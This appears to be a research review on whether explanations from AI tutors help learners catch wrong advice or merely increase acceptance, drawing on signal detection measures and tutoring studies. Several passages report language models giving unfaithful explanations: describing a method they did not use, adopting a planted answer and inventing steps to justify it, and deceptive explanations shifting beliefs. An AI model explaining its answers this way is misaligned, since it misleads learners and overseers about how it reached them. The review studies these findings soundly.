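# Do explanations from AI tutors help learners spot wrong advice, or only make them accept more of it?

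## AI tutors, their explanations, and what calibrated reliance means

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one learner at a time by setting problems, answering questions or commenting on the learner's work. Its answers, hints and verdicts all count as advice because the learner can accept or reject them. Tutors usually give reasons for their advice, which designers hope will help learners tell good advice from bad. But many experiments find that people who see an explanation accept more of both right and wrong advice.

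### Rule-based tutors and language-model tutors

The older kind of AI tutor is the intelligent tutoring system, which researchers have built since the late 1960s. VanLehn, in *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*, describes these systems as two nested loops. The outer loop picks a task, such as a physics problem. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes towards solving it, and gives feedback and hints. Andes, a tutor for introductory college physics, turns a correct step green and an incorrect one red, and gives a hint only when the student clicks a button. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, made for high schools, also gives an unrequested hint after two wrong steps in a row.

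Experts had to write the subject knowledge, the teaching strategy and every feedback rule by hand. This was slow and expensive, but it meant that a developer could trace any verdict back to a rule that a person had written. Even then, "correct" meant correct in the judgment of whoever wrote the rules. VanLehn gives the example of Sherlock, which trained US Air Force technicians to find faults in electronic equipment. Instructors at two bases disagreed about which repairs were correct because they put different values on time and spare parts. Sherlock's designers therefore avoided calling an action wrong. Instead, the feedback described what the action saved, what it used up and what some experts would do instead.

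A language-model tutor is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce text word by word. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can now make a fluent conversational tutor from a single prompt, and that products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students. Learners can ask such a tutor anything in their own words, which rule-based systems never really allowed.

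With a language model tutor, the developer gives up the hand-written rule behind each verdict. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) concludes that correctness has to come from outside the model. That is easy in programming courses, where compilers and test suites can check an answer, but no such checker exists for history or essay writing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's answers are often fluent and convincing even when they are wrong.

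### Subject explanations and system explanations

"Explanation" has two meanings in this literature. One is a subject explanation, which gives reasons why an answer is right. For example, a tutor asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm might show that 5² + 12² = 169, so the long side is 13 cm and the three sides add up to 30 cm. Language models give this kind of explanation without being asked.

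A system explanation gives the reasons for a program's actions. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, added such explanations to a program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems, in which every variable must take a value that fits a set of rules. A student who keeps starting over gets the hint "You have used the Reset button excessively" and a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" The button opens pages explaining that the software compares the student's actions with those of earlier students who learned a lot or a little. In one example, the student scores 0 for resemblance to the stronger group and 0.31 for resemblance to the weaker one, and the advice about resetting ranks first among the possible hints. The pages accurately describe what happened inside the program, because it fills them in from the same scores that triggered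 the hint, but they don't teach the algorithm.

Nothing guarantees that link in a language model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company has since replaced, as it added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This is a correct subject explanation, and a child could learn addition from it, but it is a false system explanation. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

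Other cases are less harmless. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on the reasoning steps that models write before a final answer. In some of these, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. The models usually adopted it and then justified it. Among two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one trigonometry problem with a planted hint that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards and invented intermediate values that would give 4. A student who types "I think it's 4, can you show me why?" gives the model a similar hint. The paper also describes models that write down a wrong intermediate result, say 16 cm for the long side of the triangle above, and then continue with the correct 13 without mentioning the error.

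Researchers disagree about how common this is. Barez and colleagues themselves cite a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which the written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. An unfaithful explanation need not be a bad one for a learner, because if every step of a derivation is valid, the answer is right however the model reached it. The risk is that the learner will not check the steps and will take their presence as a sign that careful working produced the answer.

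### Trust and reliance

A piece of advice is right or wrong, and the learner accepts or rejects it, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | Learner accepts | Learner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Calibrated reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Calibrated reliance |

Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Compliance means accepting wrong advice about as readily as right advice. Identifying compliance requires observing how a learner responds to many pieces of advice, because a learner could accept a single correct answer out of either good judgement or habit.

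The idea of calibration comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the risk. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. The paper gives examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers that would have helped them.

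Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust influences whether people rely on a system, but so do time pressure, workload and self-confidence. A pupil who doubts a chatbot may still copy its answer because the homework is due in ten minutes. Another may trust it completely but ignore its answer because they enjoy solving the problem alone.

A learner can have calibrated trust in a tutor without calibrated reliance on its advice. Suppose a learner knows that a tutor is right 80% of the time and so accepts 80% of its advice, picked at random. The learner's overall trust matches the tutor's accuracy, but they also accept 80% of the wrong advice. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what a machine can do. To spot wrong advice, a learner needs something like resolution for individual answers.

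### Measuring judgement and readiness to accept

Two proportions carry the information needed. H is the share of right advice that learners accept, and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, turns them into two more useful numbers:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that each piece of advice gives the learner an impression of how sound it is. Impressions of right advice form one bell curve, and impressions of wrong advice form another that is equally wide and usually lower on the scale. The learner accepts any advice whose impression falls above some cut-off. Discrimination, d', is the distance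 between the two curves, and it is zero when the learner cannot tell right advice from wrong. Acceptance bias, c, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the learner leans towards accepting advice, and a lower value means a stronger lean.

An invented example illustrates the two numbers. Suppose a class uses a tutor that gives answers without explanations, and then two versions that add different explanations, A and B. The last two columns give the share of sound decisions, in which a learner accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, for a tutor that is right 90% of the time and for one that is right half the time.

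| | H | F | d' | c | Sound decisions, tutor 90% right | Sound decisions, tutor 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 77.0% | 65.0% |
| Explanation A | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.87 | −0.85 | 84.4% | 62.0% |
| Explanation B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.26 | 83.5% | 77.5% |

With explanation A, the class accepts more right advice and more wrong advice. Learners' ability to tell the two apart (d') barely changes, from 0.84 to 0.87, while their bias towards accepting advice doubles, from −0.42 to −0.85, so the main effect is greater compliance. Explanation B improves their judgement. They accept slightly more right advice and far less wrong advice, and d' nearly doubles.

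Overall accuracy barely reflects the difference between explanations A and B when the tutor is usually right. With a tutor that is right nine times out of ten, both explanations raise the share of sound decisions from 77% to about 84%, with A slightly ahead. But learners accept 66 of every 100 wrong answers with A and 30 with B. The better the tutor, the rarer wrong answers are and the less they affect the total, so the gap shows in overall accuracy only when the tutor is poor. The overall rate of agreement with the tutor, another common measure of reliance, is even more misleading. With the 90% tutor, it rises from 77% to 88% under A and only to about 80% under B, which makes A look more successful.

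Trust ratings fail for a different reason, which is that they assess the tutor as a whole. Conati and colleagues asked students how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, with statements such as "I trust the system to deliver appropriate hints", and ratings of this kind rose when explanations were available. Students might have given higher ratings because the explanations helped them catch errors or because the explanations sounded authoritative. To distinguish between these two possibilities, a researcher has to record how learners responded to both right and wrong advice, which requires a tutor that is sometimes wrong.

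*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI advice in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. It shows that a person less accurate than the AI gets more answers right by accepting more of its advice, even with poor discrimination. The adults in its ten datasets mostly accepted too little. When the AI contradicted their first judgement, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. By the formulas above, these rates give a d' of about 0.43, which is weak discrimination, and a c of about +0.63, which is a marked reluctance to accept advice. These figures leave out the cases where person and AI agreed from the start, so they are not directly comparable with rates for all advice.

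### Why learning is different from getting the answer right

Learners often lack the knowledge to check an AI tutor's advice because that knowledge is what they are trying to learn, whereas a doctor can check a program's diagnosis against years of training. Many learners also have no initial answer to compare with the advice. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied college students using ChatGPT during quizzes. They argue that these limits undermine the usual measures of reliance, which record a person's initial decision and then whether the advice changes it. They instead coded whether the AI's response was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the final answer was right.

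The aim also differs, because hospital staff need the correct diagnosis, whoever supplies it, while teachers want pupils to be able to solve the next problem alone. A pupil who copies a hundred right answers from a tutor has an H of 1 but may have learned nothing. If a pupil accepts a wrong rule, they may apply it to every later problem of the same type.

Students can perform better with an AI tutor's help while learning less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a plain GPT-4 chatbot raised performance by about 48%, according to Tremolada, in *Ai goes into the classroom and makes maths grades soar*. When the researchers took the chatbot away, the same students got grades 17% lower than students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues concluded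 that students had used it as a "crutch". A second version with safeguards for learning largely removed the harm. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) describes several studies in which students produced better work with general-purpose chatbots, but the advantage disappeared or reversed in exams without them. Tools built for teaching tend to do better.

An explanation could therefore help a learner judge advice during a lesson but have no effect a week later, or it could teach the subject well but make the learner too ready to accept the next answer. To detect these outcomes, a study needs to record what the learner accepted and test the learner later without the tutor. Few studies include such a test. Of the 88 studies of language-model tutoring that Adak and colleagues coded, ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried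 over to new material. Many of the others were designed instead to rate the quality of the tutor's teaching or count the tasks that learners completed with its help.

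## Why an explanation could help a learner judge advice, or only persuade

An explanation could help a learner judge an AI tutor's answer by showing the steps behind it, because a mistake in one of them is a reason to doubt the answer. It could also make the answer more convincing whether or not it is right. Researchers have developed both ideas, here called the checking account and the persuasion account.

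### Explanations as something to check

Suppose a tutor gives the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm as 34 cm. A pupil who can't work out the perimeter can't tell that this is wrong. If the tutor adds that the long side is 5 + 12 = 17 cm, the pupil can check that step. A pupil who remembers that the rule involves squares will spot the mistake, and so will one who tries to draw the triangle, because sides of 5 cm and 12 cm span 17 cm only when they form a straight line. Valid steps can't lead to a wrong answer, so a pupil who can check every step will find the fault.

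*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Its main example is a program that judges whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the program, ignore it or solve the maze. If the program draws the route, the person can check the answer by tracing it. In maze experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when explanations made checking easy.

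Most explanations are less useful than a drawn route. Fok and Weld describe a program that wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlighted words sees a good reason for the label and no sign of the error. But if a program highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia giving Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, the reader can use it to verify the program's answer about where he was born.

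To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where the explanations did, people working with the AI outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people given just the AI's answers and confidence scores also outperformed both. The pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

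Even when a learner can check an explanation, finding a mistake in it doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. A route drawn through a maze may cross a wall even though the maze has an exit. A learner who finds a faulty step in a tutor's working may therefore reject a right answer, or may have to solve the whole problem alone. Fok and Weld count the time spent solving it as lost, but for a pupil that work may be the most useful part of the lesson.

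### Explanations as signs of competence

Checking an explanation takes effort, and readers have easier ways to form an opinion. Kim and colleagues list several from earlier research. Readers may judge an explanation by its fluency or by superficial signs of expertise, and they may trust a system more simply because it gives explanations. People also tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, and children can treat detail as a sign of knowledge.

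These shortcuts work fairly well with human teachers, who would struggle to give a long, fluent account of something they know nothing about. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, so the shortcuts work badly with it. Kim and colleagues suggest that models explain so much by default because companies train them partly on people's ratings, and raters prefer longer responses. This training rewards explanations that please readers, even if they don't make errors easier to find.

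In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 adults explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. People without specialist knowledge score close to chance on many of the questions, so most participants were in roughly the position of a beginner. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites similar findings that readers of long explanations tended to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic.

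Explanations often raise trust ratings too. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used software that searches for good settings, and their trust scores rose whether the explanations came as rules, pictures or ordinary language. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added text written by a language model to charts about how other AI systems reach decisions. Its 128 participants reported more understanding and trust, and trust rose more than twice as much among people with at least a master's degree, so general education apparently didn't make them more sceptical.

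An explanation isn't always enough to persuade people. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised reported trust, and they lowered it for a highly accurate system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. But noticing nonsense offers limited protection against language models, whose wrong explanations usually make sense. In some experiments with trainees, a model's wrong explanations were about as persuasive as its correct ones. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than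 honest ones did.

### Empty reasons

If the presence of a reason is enough to persuade people, an empty reason should work as well as a real one. The best-known test of this is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others a reason that added nothing to the request ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers called the empty reason "placebic" information, after the placebo pill. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

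| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for a small favour but had no effect for a large one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request and attend to its content only when it demands some effort.

Popular accounts have turned this into a rule that any "because" will persuade people, which the data can't support. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, noted that the empty reason raised agreement by only 12.5 percentage points across both sizes of favour, with a standard error of about 11 points. The rise of 33 points for small favours had a standard error of 14 and came from groups of 15 people. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*,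 did not replicate the result in further copier studies. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the content. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. But letting a stranger use a photocopier is a courtesy, and the request can't be right or wrong in the way a tutor's answer can.

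Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on software. Thirty people used a mock diet app to plan meals for an imagined mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". A third saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. Two people in the group without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The groups were tiny, but the design is useful because comparing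 real explanations with empty ones shows how much the content contributes.

A larger study found no such effect on choices. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then showed them the guesses of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw plausible explanations, each built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. When the AI disagreed with them, people in both groups switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average. Those who saw explanations gave the AI slightly higher trust ratings, although only 31 people filled in that questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people may have become attached to the choice they made first. Eiband's participants had made no earlier choice, and in that respect they were more like a learner who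 asks a tutor because they have no answer.

### The feeling of having understood

Explanations can also persuade by making a subject seem clear. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the "illusion of explanatory depth", which Rozenblit and Keil identified. People think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. Later work found the same gap in people who had read clear explanations of an AI system's behaviour. They felt they understood the system but predicted its decisions poorly.

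In education, *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) defines the illusion of understanding more broadly, to include the mistaken belief that an explanation is correct. A learner with this illusion also believes they need no more teaching on the topic, so they have little reason to check anything. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer found that learners who knew less to begin with were more susceptible.

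Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed that learners can find a wrong explanation as convincing as a correct one. They randomly assigned 149 physics learners, most of whom knew little about the subject, to one of two videos about force. One video was correct, while the other taught that a moving object stores force and needs a force to keep moving, which fits everyday experiences such as a bicycle stopping when the rider stops pedalling. The videos were about equally long and easy to follow. Both groups were equally convinced that they had understood a good explanation, but those who saw the wrong video ended up with more misconceptions and less correct knowledge.

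Chatbots can also make people feel they understand more than they do. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary language-model chat with three versions designed to make students think harder. Students who used the ordinary chat reported high understanding but learned the least.

### When it is reasonable to comply

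An explanation should change a learner's belief only if right and wrong explanations look different to that learner. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the change. For a learner who notices an apparent flaw, it is:

odds that the answer is right, after seeing the flaw = odds before × (share of right explanations that seem flawed ÷ share of wrong explanations that seem flawed)

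If right and wrong explanations seem flawed equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's learners were close to this case, since the two videos convinced them equally.

Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, so the starting odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1. A novice sees a flaw in 30% of the wrong explanations and mistakenly sees one in 5% of the right ones. For an expert, the figures are 80% and 2%.

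| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that seem flawed | 45 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Wrong answers that seem flawed | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Chance that the answer is right after seeing a flaw | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Chance that the answer is right after seeing no flaw | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Sound decisions if they reject every answer that seems flawed | 88.5% | 96.2% |
| Sound decisions if they accept everything | 90.0% | 90.0% |

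An answer is probably wrong if the expert sees a flaw in its explanation, but it is still more likely right than wrong if the novice sees one, because most of what looks wrong to a novice is the novice's own misunderstanding. A novice who acts on these doubts makes slightly fewer sound decisions than one who accepts everything. With a tutor this accurate, rejecting answers that seem flawed would improve the novice's decisions only if seeming flaws were more than nine times as common in wrong explanations as in right ones, and for this novice they are only six times as common.

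Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure a piece of information by how much it improves the decisions of someone who uses it perfectly. By that measure, the flaws the novice sees add nothing, since the best policy is to accept the answer whether or not the novice sees a flaw, while the flaws the expert sees add 6.2 sound decisions per hundred. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't help an ideal reasoner who already has the AI's answer and all the information behind it. Explanations are useful only because people can't work out everything that follows from the information they have.

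Compliance can therefore be a sensible strategy, even though it leads the novice to accept all 100 wrong answers. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the person, given what the person knew at the time, so they would not call this overreliance. A person who is right 60% of the time would be foolish to overrule a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the system turns out to be wrong.

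The case for compliance is weaker in tutoring. It depends on the learner knowing how accurate the tutor is, and a child with a new chatbot doesn't know this. Accuracy also varies by topic. If the tutor is right only 60% of the time on the hard questions pupils bring to it, an answer in which the novice sees a flaw has only a 20% chance of being right. The two kinds of mistake may also not be equally harmful. If accepting a wrong rule does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the novice should reject an answer that seems flawed, even from the 90% tutor.

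Learners also don't have to choose on the spot, because they can ask a teacher or look the answer up. The novice sees flaws in 75 of the 1,000 answers, and 30 of those answers are wrong. Checking just those 75 elsewhere would catch almost a third of the tutor's errors.

### What a beginner is able to check

The novice in the example sees so few flaws because beginners lack much of the knowledge needed for checking. Even tracing a route through a maze requires knowing what counts as a valid route. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into groups, which found that a member with the right answer can persuade the others only if the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. A pupil who has never learned Pythagoras' theorem can read every line of a calculation and still not know whether the lengths should be squared. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that understanding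 an explanation doesn't always lead to trust, and that people may need trust precisely because explanation is difficult.

Beginners can still catch some errors. Suppose a tutor explains that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 because you add the tops and then the bottoms. A pupil who doesn't know how to add fractions may still know that 2/5 is less than a half, and that adding a positive number to a half can't give less than a half. Beginners can also notice when parts of an explanation contradict each other, and Kim and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept wrong answers when the explanations contained such contradictions. But these errors are easier to catch than a consistent explanation built on a false idea, like the video about stored force, which gives a beginner no sign that anything is wrong.

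Over many lessons, explanations could improve or damage a learner's ability to check advice. Correct explanations teach the rules the learner needs to judge later ones. But if the learner accepts a wrong explanation, correct ones may later look flawed because they conflict with it.

### What each account predicts

The predictions below are in terms of H and F (acceptance of right and wrong advice), d' (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias).

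| | If explanations help people check | If explanations mainly persuade |
|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | d' rises little or not at all, and rises more as learners gain knowledge | H and F both rise, so c falls while d' barely changes |
| **Easily checked subjects** | F falls and d' rises, for example in arithmetic or in code that the learner can run | F rises about as much as in subjects that are hard to check |
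| **Long explanations** | Extra steps help only if learners can check them, and padding makes checking harder | H and F rise with length, even when the extra text adds nothing |

Both accounts could be right about the same explanation. It might help learners catch some errors and also make them more willing to accept the rest, which would raise d' and lower c.

The prediction about length also applies to learning. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), short explanations by experts helped learners who started with higher scores. Judge models rated a language model's longer explanations higher, but people who read them did no better than people who studied alone. The subgroup analyses were exploratory, so this is only weak evidence that extra text can hinder learning.

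A novice who has good reason to accept the tutor's answers can look much like one persuaded by fluent writing, because both accept most wrong answers. The size of the change in confidence can help tell them apart. In the example above, an explanation with no visible flaw should raise the novice's confidence only from 0.90 to 0.92, so a much larger rise would suggest persuasion. A researcher could also tell learners that the tutor is right only half the time. An answer would then have a 0.14 chance of being right if the novice saw a flaw in its explanation, and a novice who was weighing the evidence would start rejecting such answers.

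## Studies of tutoring systems before language models

An explanation can help a learner check an AI tutor's advice only if the learner reads the explanation. Researchers studied whether learners read explanations in earlier, rule-based tutors. Those tutors' hints were usually correct, so the studies measured attention, trust and learning far more often than the ability to spot a mistake.

### Skipping to the answer

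Many rule-based tutors give hints in stages. The first hint points to a general idea, later ones are more specific, and the last one gives the answer. A student who keeps clicking can reach the answer in a few seconds without reading any of the reasons.

In *Limitations of Student Control*, Aleven and Koedinger (2000) asked whether students know when they need help. Later studies of help-seeking were discouraging. *The Help Tutor Roll Aleven McLaren*, a project page from the learning research centre LearnLab, cites a 2006 paper by Aleven and colleagues in which rapid, repeated requests for help made up 30% of students' actions. That share could reflect a few students making such requests constantly or many making them occasionally.

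In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) observed 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who were using a mathematics tutor to learn to draw scatterplots. An observer watched each pupil about eight times, for 20 seconds each time. The researchers were looking for "gaming the system", their term for exploiting the tutor's help and feedback instead of thinking about the material. Some pupils clicked through the hints until the answer appeared, and others typed 1, 2, 3, 4 until the tutor accepted a number.

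The observers saw 24% of pupils gaming at least once. That figure includes pupils who guessed, so it doesn't show how many skipped to the last hint. It probably understates gaming overall, because the observers watched each pupil for less than three minutes in total. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students game at least some of the time across several tutoring systems. In Baker's study, gaming took up only 3% of class time. Rapid clicks produce many actions in very little time, which helps explain why this share is so much lower than the 30% figure for actions.

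Pupils who gamed the system learned less. The eight who did it most scored 44% on the final test, compared with 78% for pupils the observers never saw gaming. But the heavy gamers had known less at the start, so Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 pupils who never gamed and had equally low starting scores. Those pupils averaged 68%, but with only eight heavy gamers, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). In the wider group, more gaming went with lower final scores even after the researchers allowed for starting knowledge and general achievement. Inactivity and reading magazines had no clear link with scores, which suggests that lost time was not the main problem.

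Boredom doesn't seem to explain the gaming either. Pupils who gamed more also talked more with teachers and classmates about the work. Baker and colleagues thought it more likely that these pupils felt helpless or cared more about their performance than about learning.

A pupil who clicks straight to the last hint accepts the answer without considering the reasons for it. If the tutor is always right, the pupil misses a chance to learn but still gets the right answer. A pupil with the same habit would accept every error from a tutor that makes mistakes, even errors that the explanation made easy to spot.

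### Explaining why the tutor gave a hint

Conati and colleagues studied system explanations, the pages that open when a student asks why the software gave a particular hint, whereas the hints in Baker's study were about the subject. They recruited 72 people on a university campus to learn an algorithm for constraint problems. The software classified 25 of them as learning well and gave them no hints. Of the rest, 30 could open explanations of their hints and 17 received hints without explanations.

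Twenty-four of the 30 students opened an explanation at least once. On average, those 24 opened one for three quarters of their hints and looked at the pages for 38.5 seconds per hint, as measured by an eye-tracker. The time ranged from under a second to 140 seconds. The students were paid volunteers, and the researchers had shown them how to open the pages, so pupils in an ordinary lesson might well read less.

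Compared with the control group, students who opened explanations said they trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to receive them again. They did not learn measurably more. On average, they made 49% of the possible improvement between the first test and the last, compared with 45% in the control group.

The rise in trust is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison left out the six students who could open explanations but never did. One of them wrote that the hint hadn't seemed useful, so they had no reason to expect more from the explanation. The control group had no explanations to open, so students with the same attitude stayed in it and could lower its average trust rating. Some of the difference in trust may therefore have existed before anyone read an explanation.

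Conati and colleagues also tested whether some kinds of student benefited more than others. Students who scored low on conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes being organised and diligent, tended to learn more with explanations than without, while highly conscientious students tended to learn less. But the researchers tested 11 traits and abilities. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold for significance.

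The result for reading ability was statistically stronger. With explanations, good readers found the hints less confusing and weaker readers found them more confusing. The explanation pages contained a lot of text, which gave students who struggled to read it one more thing to work out.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) followed up the finding about conscientiousness in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They selected students who scored low on both that trait and need for cognition, the inclination to enjoy effortful thinking. Conati's earlier study had found that people with a low need for cognition paid less attention to explanations. In the new version of the software, the first explanation page opened automatically beside the hint, and if students tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message urged them to keep reading. The control group had the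 original button.

| | Button only (16 students) | Page opens automatically (20 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Average attention to explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average share of possible improvement achieved | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The averages leave out a few students with extreme values or missing eye-tracking data. Most of the increase in attention came from the page opening automatically, since seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it. Of the nine control students who never opened an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button and four didn't see a need for an explanation.

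The gap in learning is 2.88 standard deviations, and the paper's own scale counts 1.2 as very large. The explanations may not have caused all of it. The researchers also changed the size and colour of the hint's text in the new version to make it stand out, so students may have learned more because they noticed the hints. The control group also did unusually badly, with an average improvement of 0.2, compared with 0.45 for Conati's earlier control group, which received no explanations.

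Bahel and colleagues also found that students who looked at explanations for longer tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.5. But they pooled both groups, and one group was higher on both attention and learning, so the correlation could appear even if extra reading made no difference within either group. The two control students who spent longest on the later pages learned very little.

Explanations affected trust and learning differently in the two studies. Students in Conati's study reported more trust with explanations but learned no more. Students in Bahel's study learned more when the explanations opened automatically and said they understood the hints better, but their trust ratings did not clearly change. Both of Bahel's groups could read explanations, which may be why trust differed so little. Even so, a rise in trust does not reliably show that explanations help students learn.

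Shorter explanations can also help students learn. *XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent* (2023) tested a tutor for probability exercises that suggested whether the student should solve a problem alone, solve it with the tutor or watch the tutor solve it. Some students also got a sentence on why the suggestion was worth following, which the software matched to whether they cared more about learning or saving time. These students learned more than those who got suggestions without reasons and those who got no suggestions. The sentences were meant to encourage students to follow the suggestions and gave them little help in judging them. If the suggestions were good, students could have learned more just by following them more often.

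### Real and empty reasons for recommended exercises

In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022) compared real and empty explanations in an experiment with 37 students aged 13 to 18. The students worked on Wiski, a website with more than 1,000 multiple-choice mathematics exercises. After each of five exercises, the site recommended three more. The students could pick one of these or choose their own from the full list.

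Twelve students saw a real explanation, which said that the exercise matched their level, estimated how many attempts they would need and included a chart of how many attempts similar students had taken. Another 12 saw an empty explanation, which said only that Wiski's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The other 13 saw none. Afterwards, all of them answered questions about whether the site seemed competent, honest and concerned for their interests, whether they would return to it and how clear its reasons were. The researchers averaged the answers into a trust score and also asked the students directly about their trust in the recommendations.

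| | Real explanation, compared with none | Empty explanation, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Combined trust score | Higher | No clear difference |
| Direct question about trust | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Recommendations accepted | More | More |

The real explanation also raised the combined trust score compared with the empty one, so the content made some difference to how students saw the site. Part of this increase is built into the measure, because the score includes a question about how well the site explains its recommendations.

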